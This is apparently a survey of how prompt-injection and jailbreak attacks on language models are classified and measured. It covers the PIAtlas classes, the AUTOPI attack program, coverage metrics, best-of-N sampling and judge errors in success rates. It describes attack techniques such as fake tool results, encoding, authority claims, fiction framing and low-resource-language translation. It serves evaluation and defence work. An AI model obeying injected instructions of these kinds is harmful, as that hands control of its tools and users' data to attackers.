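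| Attacker's target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together the three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 without the two that HarmBench tests with only a few methods. The paper's tables put InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, which contradicts the paper's claim that no cells overlap. HarmBench shares no cells with either. Adding three more jailbreak benchmarks covered no new cells.

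The grid is good at revealing omissions. For example, none of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service. One published attack of this kind makes reasoning models write up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that checks only whether the answer is harmful would miss this attack because it doesn't measure cost or delay.

An empty cell does not show that an attack is impossible or even rare. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection is empty, yet two of the benchmarks test that attack. It is empty because each type can occupy only one cell, and the types that involve indirect injection are all in other rows.

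The sorting is more reliable for cells than for types. When two experts sorted 115 attacks independently, they chose the same cell for 86.1% but the same type for only 70.4%. A different language model's classifications matched the original automatic ones on 80.5% of cells and 63.0% of types. Experts also reviewed 200 of the automatic classifications and judged 92.0% correct (95% confidence interval 87.4% to 95.0%).

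Iyer and colleagues also checked how many attacks the extraction had missed. In 13 papers, an expert found 85 attacks, and the model had extracted 76 of them. All nine that it missed were lesser-known. This is a weakness because people consult such a list partly to learn about attacks they have not heard of.

### PIAtlas and its six classes

In PIAtlas, published in October 2026, Damianakis and Psounis started by asking what a model does before it follows an instruction, rather than by collecting attacks. In their simplified account, the model makes six decisions: it reads the text, works out who wrote it, ranks the instruction against others, weighs the reasons for complying, considers the situation, and chooses how to reply. An attacker with a fixed goal can change the part of the text that affects each decision, which gives six classes of attack. They divide these into 34 techniques and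 131 sub-techniques.

They then collected 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them. Of these, 4,663 were templates from 13 benchmarks. The other 4,000 were a random sample from a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could revise their attacks after seeing the results. One of the researchers labeled 300 examples without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels closely matched.

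| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction, for example by adding a step to the user's task | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a fake tool result | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
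| Social engineering | The reason to comply, for example by claiming urgency | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, for example by calling it a game | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one attack can belong to several classes. Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who can adapt favour the classes that benchmarks undersample. This is clearest for obfuscation. Scenario framing is an exception, as the competition's attackers used it less than the benchmarks do.

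Part of the difference comes from a single benchmark, ASB, which supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, almost none of which use obfuscation or social engineering. Without ASB, the benchmark share for social engineering would rise from 29% to about 52%, removing more than half of the gap, but the share for obfuscation would rise only to about 9%. The competition also involved one kind of application, an email assistant. Only about 2% of distinct submissions to this and another competition succeeded, so the shares mostly show what attackers tried rather than what worked.

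The researchers also tested whether a program could find the same groups without the labels. The program converted each benchmark template into a list of numbers and sorted similar lists into 33 clusters. The researchers then scored how well the clusters matched the labels, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. An ordinary conversion scored 0.36. Instructing the program to represent how an attack was built, rather than the content requested, raised the score to 0.51. Grouping the templates by benchmark alone scored 0.40.

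Clusters of this kind partly reflect each benchmark's writing style. In a coarser sorting of the same templates into ten clusters, two templates with the same techniques landed together 98% of the time when they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time when they came from different ones. Random pairs landed together 15% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that attacks with the same techniques form a single natural group across benchmarks.

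### What would show that the six classes are incomplete?

Damianakis and Psounis call the completeness of their classes a falsifiable hypothesis. An experiment could test it by comparing two injections that make the same request, reach the model in the same way, and match in all six parts. If one consistently worked much more often than the other, something outside the six classes would have to explain the difference.

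Labelling more attacks is unlikely to refute the hypothesis, because the rules assign any injection that fits no other class to instruction manipulation. An attack that worked in a completely new way could go unnoticed in that class, which already contains 99% of the templates. The researchers also examined 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. They matched 779 to their classes and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. This is some evidence that the six classes are complete, but the researchers who designed the scheme also decided what fell outside it.

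The researchers would add a class for an attack only if the attack worked through a new mechanism, could not be described as a technique in an existing class, appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and called for a different defence. These rules are sensible for keeping a list stable, but a new mechanism found in a single experiment would show that the list was incomplete, even if the list did not change.

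### Trying a type once

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides evidence on whether types are uniform. Its attack program, also called AUTOPI, uses a language model to write an injection for every sub-technique in PIAtlas. The researchers tested the program against an agent using the open model Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, where each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal.

AUTOPI first made one attempt per sub-technique, plus a standard opening attack. It broke 24.4% of the scenarios, and 26 of the 34 techniques worked at least once. It then revised each failed injection three times, which raised the share of broken scenarios to 42.9% and the number of working techniques to 31. A tester who had stopped after the first round could have wrongly concluded that those five additional techniques were harmless. The three techniques that never worked for AUTOPI worked for a competing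 attack program.

A success is also weak evidence of how dangerous an attack type is. AUTOPI counts a technique as covered if it works once, so a technique that breaks one scenario adds as much to the coverage score as one that breaks hundreds. It covered all four scenario-framing techniques with 16 successes, out of about 400 scenarios broken.

"Coverage" here means the share of techniques that succeeded, so it depends on the model as well as the test. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant model, AUTOPI attempted all 34 techniques but succeeded with only 9. Someone who read "9 of 34 techniques covered" might think the tester had skipped the other 25. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reporting attempts and successes for each technique.

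Leaving out a type can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that *R_c* is the share of scenarios in which a model resists the best attacks of class *c*. If a test includes only the classes in *S*, while *C* contains all of them, then

min over *c* in *S* of *R_c* ≥ min over *c* in *C* of *R_c*.

A test cannot underestimate a model's worst-case robustness, but it may greatly overestimate it by missing the model's weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attack program in 60% of scenarios. When the program had to use one form of structural spoofing, the model resisted in 36%. The general program could use that technique too, so having a technique available did not mean that the search explored it thoroughly.

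### How finely should the types be cut?

A coverage figure also depends on how the researchers divide up the attacks. These figures all come from the same two studies of attack types and the AUTOPI experiment on Qwen3.6-35B:

| Attacks | Units counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together | Cells in the audit's grid | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together | Types that belong to those cells | About 80% |
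| AgentDojo | Cells in the audit's grid | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| AgentDojo | PIAtlas classes | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| AUTOPI's successful injections | PIAtlas classes | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| AUTOPI's successful injections | PIAtlas techniques | 31 of 34 (91%) |
| AUTOPI's successful injections | PIAtlas sub-techniques | 78 of 132 (59%) |

Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure. The 80% figure is high because researchers have described many ways to get harmful content and few ways to disrupt a service. A neglected threat may still be serious, which is a good reason not to weight cells by the number of types in them, but it does not show that all cells matter equally, as a plain count of cells assumes.

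Dividing the rows or columns further can raise the percentage, although they also argue that it could only lower it. If they split the "harmful content" row into weapons and cybercrime, and HarmBench had tested its four techniques on both, the benchmarks would cover 10 of 30 cells, or 33%, without anyone running a new test.

A count of attack types is most useful when two tests use the same list. It can then show, for example, that one test includes obfuscation and the other does not, but not what share of all possible attacks either test has covered.

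### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Software engineers have argued for years about a similar measure called code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. They often measure it because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons, or small computing units, that at least one test activates. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that ordinary tests left much of a network unexamined.

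Later studies examined whether tests that activated more neurons also found more defects. Harel-Canada (2019) modified two well-known attack programs to raise neuron coverage. In most set-ups, tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and produced less varied outputs. A version of this study appeared as *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

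*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated to raise coverage. Coverage rose, but the networks' quality did not improve with it. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack from image research, was also more effective than the program that aimed for coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title.

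Some measures of neuron coverage divide each neuron's activity into many small ranges. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found adversarial examples throughout this divided space, while natural images occupied little of it. If errors are everywhere, a program can find some as it raises coverage, even if the coverage score didn't guide it to them. The debate continues in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026), in which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues critically review a newer measure that treats each layer of a network separately and accounts for the distribution of the data.

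Attack types are a better guide to failures than neurons are, because most attack types are listed after researchers have seen them work on some model, whereas a neuron activating is not itself a fault. But coverage and success also conflict in the AUTOPI experiment. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, the program that tried every type broke 42.9% of scenarios using 31 techniques, while a version that kept revising one strong opening attack broke 67.0% using 20.

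Which version found more failures depends on what counts as a failure. An operator who wants to know how many tasks an attacker could hijack would learn more from the 67.0%, while a developer trying to fix the model's different weaknesses might learn more from the 31 techniques. The broader search understated how often an attacker could succeed.

### Estimating the types nobody has seen

Testers can get some idea of what even an incomplete list is missing if they know how often each type occurs. They can use a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed in the 1940s. Good published it in 1953, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). Ecologists use it to estimate how likely they are to find a new species, and *STADS* (2018) applied it to software testing.

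Suppose that a tester randomly selects 200 attacks from those sent to a chatbot and sorts them into 30 types. Twelve of the types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will be of a new type is

*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 200 = 6%,

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of attacks. At that rate, the tester can expect to examine about 17 more attacks before finding a new type.

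To see why this works, take one of the 200 attacks and ask whether its type also appears among the other 199. For 12 of the attacks, it does not. Each of those would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the others. In general, if type *i* has probability *p_i*, the chance that attack number *n* belongs to a type not seen before is

Σ *p_i* (1 − *p_i*)^(*n* − 1).

The expected number of types seen exactly once among *n* attacks is *n* times this sum, so *f*₁/*n* estimates the sum.

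The 6% is the chance of meeting an unseen type, not the share of types that remain unseen. A handful of uncommon types or thousands of extremely rare ones could produce the same figure. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the attacks. If the tester merged the 12 rare types into three broader ones with four attacks each, *f*₁ and the estimate would both fall to zero, although nobody had learned anything new about attacks. The six PIAtlas classes are all common in the labelled data, so the estimated chance of a seventh is also zero, and the rule that assigns every odd case to instruction manipulation helps keep it at zero.

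The method also assumes that every attack is drawn independently from the same distribution, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states. Real attackers copy one another and change their methods when a defence blocks them. Software testers can better meet the assumption by using a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs, and keeping its settings fixed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a fuzzer has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that it will generate an input that exposes one. But the bound covers only inputs generated by the fuzzer, and an attacker may choose very different ones.

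### Are researchers running out of new attacks?

Iyer and colleagues report a novelty rate of about 18%, the share of mentions (1,173 of 6,366) in which a paper presented the attack as its own invention. This rate looks like a Good–Turing estimate but measures something else. Papers are a poor random sample of attacks, since researchers write many papers to announce something new. Papers also mention famous attacks repeatedly, which lowers the rate. Counting each distinct attack once gives a rate of 45%, because 1,133 of the 2,521 attacks were still classed as novel after checks.

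A new attack can also belong to an existing type. Almost all the new attacks fit types already on the audit's list, partly because 60 of those types were catch-alls that each held at least ten techniques. The paper's data support the conclusion that about a fifth of the mentions came from papers announcing the attack mentioned, but not the paper's broader claim that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the list.

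The change over time is more informative than the 18% itself:

| Period | Share of mentions that were new attacks |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 52.4% |
| Second half of 2023 | 26.9% |
| First half of 2024 | 19.1% |
| Second half of 2024 | 14.7% |
| First half of 2025 | 16.8% |
| Second half of 2025 | 17.9% |
| First half of 2026 | 20.4% |

The first figure comes from only three papers. The rate has risen since late 2024, whereas it should eventually fall towards zero if researchers were running out of attacks to invent. The true rate may be higher, because the extraction tended to miss lesser-known attacks, or lower, because some authors may have exaggerated how original their attacks were. Nothing in the table suggests that a list of named attacks is close to complete, and the table can't be used to estimate what share is missing.

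### Red teaming that rewards variety

An automated attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked before. In the AUTOPI experiment, a competing program trained by reinforcement learning broke about twice as many scenarios as the type-by-type search, but more than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. Several research teams therefore also reward their attack programs for variety.

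Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, do this by setting requirements for the whole set of attacks. The program looks for prompts that cause the most serious failures, within a limited number of prompts. The prompts must differ enough from one another, and the set must reach a minimum coverage of six categories of failure, such as data theft and misuse of tools. The coverage score for a set of prompts *A* is

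*C*(*A*) = (1/6) × the number of categories *j* in which the best prompt scores above *τ_j*,

where *τ_j* is the threshold for counting a failure in category *j*.

On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities across all six categories, while human experts found 12 and another automated method found 23 with the same number of queries. Wei and colleagues attribute part of this result to the requirements for variety and coverage. The larger number of vulnerabilities is stronger evidence than the full coverage score, since six successful prompts, one per category, would score 100%.

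Variety is also hard to measure fairly. AUTOPI searches through the PIAtlas types, so it has an advantage when the score counts those types. Its successes covered 31 techniques, against 22 for the best competitor, but it also had more successes to count. When Damianakis and Psounis compared 98 successes from each program, the lead shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. They also measured variety by comparing the texts directly, without using the types. On the full set of scenarios, the best competitor matched AUTOPI by one such measure and beat it by another.

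### Does variety help against new attacks?

Developers often train a model on the attacks that red teamers find. If the attacks are too similar, the model may learn to recognise a particular phrasing instead of ignoring instructions from untrusted sources. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found signs of this problem when they trained a model on automatically generated attacks, most of which followed two templates. Damianakis and Psounis report that the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

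He and colleagues responded by rewarding their attack program for strategies that its earlier attacks did not explain. They trained a model on the resulting attacks and tested it against six programs that revised their injections after each failure. None succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on another. If each program attacked 40 cases, as in the team's earlier comparison of defences, those averages represent 7 and 9 successes out of 240.

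Besides using varied attacks, this defence's training taught the model to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. The low success rates therefore cannot show how much the variety contributed. A jailbreak study that Damianakis and Psounis cite comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. It kept the amount of training data fixed and found that models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when the data covered more attack skills.

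SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, trained models on only two simple kinds of attack, and its developers reported that it also resisted stronger, unfamiliar ones. Attackers later broke its successor by adapting their attacks to it. Training on a few kinds of attack can therefore protect a model against some new ones but still leave it vulnerable to an attacker who studies the defence.

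Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on AUTOPI's attacks, so they do not know whether its wider coverage would produce a stronger defence. They propose training models on equal numbers of attacks from AUTOPI and its competitors, then comparing how well the models withstand adaptive attacks that were not in the training data.

Even a positive result would not show whether evaluators can predict a model's resistance to new attack types from its resistance to known ones. Evaluators could study this by testing many models on five of the six PIAtlas classes, predicting how each model would do on the sixth, and then running that test. But the study would measure prediction only between known types, and a new type might differ more from all of them than they differ from one another.

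## When can two attack success rates be compared?

People usually compare attack success rates to judge which of two models is safer or which of two attacks works better. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, argues that these comparisons often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

The paper begins with a medical analogy in which 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These percentages describe the patients in the trial, but anyone who concludes that the drug is better is also using them to estimate survival among future patients. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, a larger trial would not have helped, because the two percentages would still have been estimates of different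 things.

An ASR is an estimate too. What it estimates depends on the threat model, with its distribution *D* of harmful requests and its test of success *s*, and on the rule for combining attempts. If the attacker gets one attempt per request, the quantity is

*α* = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*), *P*) = 1 ],

where *P* is a random request from *D* and *L*(*P*) is the system's reply under attack. Nobody can try every request in *D* or apply *s* without mistakes, so a tester uses a list of *n* requests and a judge *J*, and reports

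ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *J*(*L*(*P_i*), *P_i*).

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing two ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two values of *α* would answer the researchers' question. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures its own *α*. Confidence intervals don't establish either requirement, because they account for chance in the choice of requests but not for a biased judge or a comparison between two different quantities.

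### One reply against 392

A 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues fails the first requirement. They compared their attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG, which searches for gibberish strings, on a Llama 2 chat model. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG.

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and generated eight replies with each, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed that one. GCG searched for 500 steps on each request but generated only one reply. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 replies succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single reply succeeds.

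A simple formula shows how much this matters. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 39% for 50 attempts and 98% for 392. If this attack got 392 attempts and an attack with a 31% chance per attempt got only one, the first would look about three times as effective as the second.

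Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from different steps of its search. They claim only that the published figures can't show whether GCG would win.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded 32% of the time. The rewriting attack could collect up to 25 replies per request, while DeepInception got one. When each could collect at most five, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack scored 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to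 one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

### Repeating a plain request

Generation Exploitation changes a model's settings. An important one is temperature, which makes word choice more random as it rises. Changing the settings might still make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues tested for this effect on Llama 2 chat models with the original 100 requests, generating 49 replies to each request at each setting.

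On the larger model, the success rate for single replies stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies, however, rose with temperature. Many requests that had worked reliably became less reliable, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. An invented example with 100 requests shows why this affects the two rates differently:

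| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 easy requests, chance per reply | 100% | 80% |
| 80 hard requests, chance per reply | 0% | 5% |
| Success rate with one reply | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate with 49 replies | 20% | about 94% |

The average reply is no more dangerous at the high temperature, but an attacker who can ask repeatedly gets far more harmful content from the model.

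The same effect can make an elaborate jailbreak look better than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

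The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. The models are from 2023, and these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Anyone who reports the best of *K* attempts for a jailbreak should also report the best of *K* for the plain request. The comparison would be stricter still if testers made small random changes to the plain request before each attempt.

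Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature, their software's default. When they made each of their 50 plain requests once, the smaller Llama 2 model gave no successful replies. When they made each request 100 times, 50% of the requests succeeded, according to a Qwen3 model that judged how specific and convincing the replies were. One of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%.

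### When some requests are harder than others

The repeated-attempt formula applies to one request at a time. Applying it to the average success rate of a whole test usually overestimates success, because repeated attempts help little on requests where the attack has almost no chance.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues, allows the chance to vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. After many attempts *N*, the success rate is then approximately

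1 − *c* × *N*^(−*a*),

where the constant *c* depends on *a* and *b*. When *a* is small, many requests have a chance close to zero, and the success rate rises slowly. The table uses *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 4, which Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation. The average chance per attempt is 9.1% in both columns.

| Attempts per request | If every request has the same chance | If the chances vary |
|---|---|---|
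| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The curve they fitted to make these predictions applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

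Success rates rise with the number of attempts, but faster for some attacks than for others, so the ranking of two attacks can change. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the request did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A claim that one attack is stronger than another therefore has to state the number of attempts.

Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 also rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model gave a 17.8% success rate for a single prompt injection attempt against an agent that operates a graphical interface, without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. If every attack goal had had an independent 17.8% chance each time, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts.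 Probably some goals were much harder than others, or attempts on the same goal tended to fail together. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment the attack never worked in 200 attempts. A single figure for the model would not show how the rate varied with the number of attempts, the safeguards and the environment.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

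Even when two tests estimate comparable quantities, the judge may distort one more than the other. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes by mistake. A fraction *α* of attacks succeed and 1 − *α* fail, so on average

reported ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

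Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems, each of which gives a harmful reply half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. Their figures imply these counts for 100 replies from each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
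| Harmless replies the judge counts | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably less safe, and knowing that the judge is 80% accurate on both wouldn't reveal the problem. A tester who knows the two error rates for each system can reverse the formula:

*α* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for System A and the same answer for System B. But the tester needs enough human labels to estimate both error rates for every system, and jailbreak studies rarely check their judges separately for each model.

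The choice of judge can change how large the gap between two models appears. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models. Their first judge, which searched the replies for a fixed list of refusal phrases, gave success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 and 40.8% for Llama 3.1, which suggested that the newer model was much less safe. A second judge, a language model that read the replies, gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%.

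The first judge's list contained only straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 often wrote its refusals with curly ones. The judge therefore counted refusals such as "I can’t help" as successful attacks. At least 49 of the 102 successes recorded against Llama 3.1 were such refusals. Removing them would lower its attack success rate to about 21% and close most of the gap.

Wan and colleagues also used their eight judges to score replies from Llama 2. The two judges that differed most on Llama 3 ranked the two models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 1.9% for Llama 3 and 4.4% for Llama 2, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7% for Llama 3 and 3.5% for Llama 2. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews by Llama 3, while the moderation tool had flagged Llama 3's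 refusals to help with bombs because they mentioned bombs.

Larger differences are more likely to hold when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that alters a model's internals to suppress refusals. Under all eight of their judges, its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. Readers can trust that ranking without knowing which judge is best, but a three-point gap doesn't warrant the same trust.

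The choice of judge can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the replies back. It ranked first of the eight attacks, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the judge looked for refusal phrases, and last, with 2.7%, when the judge was the Qwen3 model. Many replies neither refused nor helped. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 replies from Vicuna, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request.

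### Repeated attempts multiply false alarms

When a tester counts a request as broken after any success, each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with 50 independent attempts per request, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count about 39.5% of requests as broken even if the model never gave a harmful reply. This figure comes from the repeated-attempt formula, with the judge's false positive rate in place of *p*.

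Judging errors weaken the evidence from repeating plain requests. In the test with 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% under the judge that looked for refusal phrases, partly because it counted incoherent replies that contained no refusal. The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured at a high temperature may be too high for the same reason. The 42% from human reading suggests that repeated requests produce real failures, though fewer than some judges count.

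*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this error can change which attack looks best. One attack it tested, best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the automated judge. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of its reported successes that people confirmed), best-of-N fell from first place to last.

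That correction can only lower a rate, because it doesn't count successes that the judge missed. The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request instead of stopping at the first, since they are less likely to all be false alarms. Taking a vote among several judges was less helpful. On some requests the judges nearly always agreed with one another but disagreed with people.

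### What do researchers count as success?

Judges sometimes disagree because they use different definitions of harm, and then neither has made a mistake. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the model they used as a judge.

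An attack success rate depends on what counts as a success. Wan and colleagues had one judge score on a scale from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% when only the top score did, as in some papers. Niloy and Rahaman's second judge distinguished usable harmful content from partial or heavily qualified help. The overall rate was 29.1% when both counted, but 2.6% when only usable content did. They decided to count both after seeing the results. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge had.

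When Wan and colleagues labelled replies themselves, they used different standards for different requests. Fake news counted as a success only if it could plausibly do harm, which excluded obvious jokes. For requests for help with weapons or hacking, a reply that gave steps counted even if the steps would not work. Another researcher could reasonably require working steps. Either definition allows a fair comparison as long as the tester applies it to both systems and the judge follows it.

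### Test prompts that break no policy

The requests themselves can also make a test invalid. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to represent 16 kinds of content that AI companies prohibit. Without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of these requests were counted as successful attacks on the first attempt, depending on the model, and in some categories more than 80% were. But the requests included "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?", which a model can answer without doing anything wrong.

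Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. Many of the requests were questions about whether the model could do something prohibited, rather than instructions to do it. Llama 3 responded to a question about whether it could produce many posts for a campaign with a request for more details. It refused the one request that clearly broke the policy.

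Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that the models often broke OpenAI's ban on political activities. No matter how accurate the judge was, the requests don't support that conclusion.

Faulty requests distort a comparison less when all the attacks use the same list. The plain requests and the best jailbreak on Llama 2 used the same 160 prompts, so the small gap between them still suggests that the jailbreak added little. But if many of the requests are harmless, the comparison provides little evidence of how well either method obtains seriously harmful content.

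Attack success rates are especially hard to compare between subjects. If a model answers 60% of requests about adult content and 20% of requests about crime, it may be less careful about adult content, or the adult requests may have been milder. Researchers have no standard way to make requests equally difficult across subjects. They could make the comparison meaningful by sampling both sets from real use, which would show which kind of request the model mishandles more often in practice, though not which subject it is inherently weaker on.

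### Reporting many configurations

Most attacks can be configured in more than one way, and researchers often publish the success rate of the best configuration. Against Claude 2, one attack that disguises requests as code succeeded 24% of the time when it used Python and 74% when it used Go. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes that researchers list every configuration they tested and report three numbers: the average success rate, the best success rate, and the share of requests on which at least one configuration worked (union coverage).

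The test used two attacks and 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the prompt after reading the target model's replies. Three different sets of instructions for that second model, each run with a limit of one, two or three rounds, gave nine configurations. The other attack, bijection learning, teaches the target model a letter code and then makes the request in that code. The test included 36 versions of this attack.

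| Attack and model | Average | Best | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

All three columns are valid success rates, but they measure different things. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" both for the best configuration's success rate and for the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. For PAIR on Mistral, the first is 69% and the second is 88%.

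Maple and colleagues also propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure,

VSM = (best ASR − average ASR) / best ASR.

A VSM near 0 means the best configuration is typical, and a VSM near 1 means it is exceptional. Suppose one attack has a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, while another has a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. The second attack has a higher average rate, 40% compared with 16%, even though its best rate is lower.

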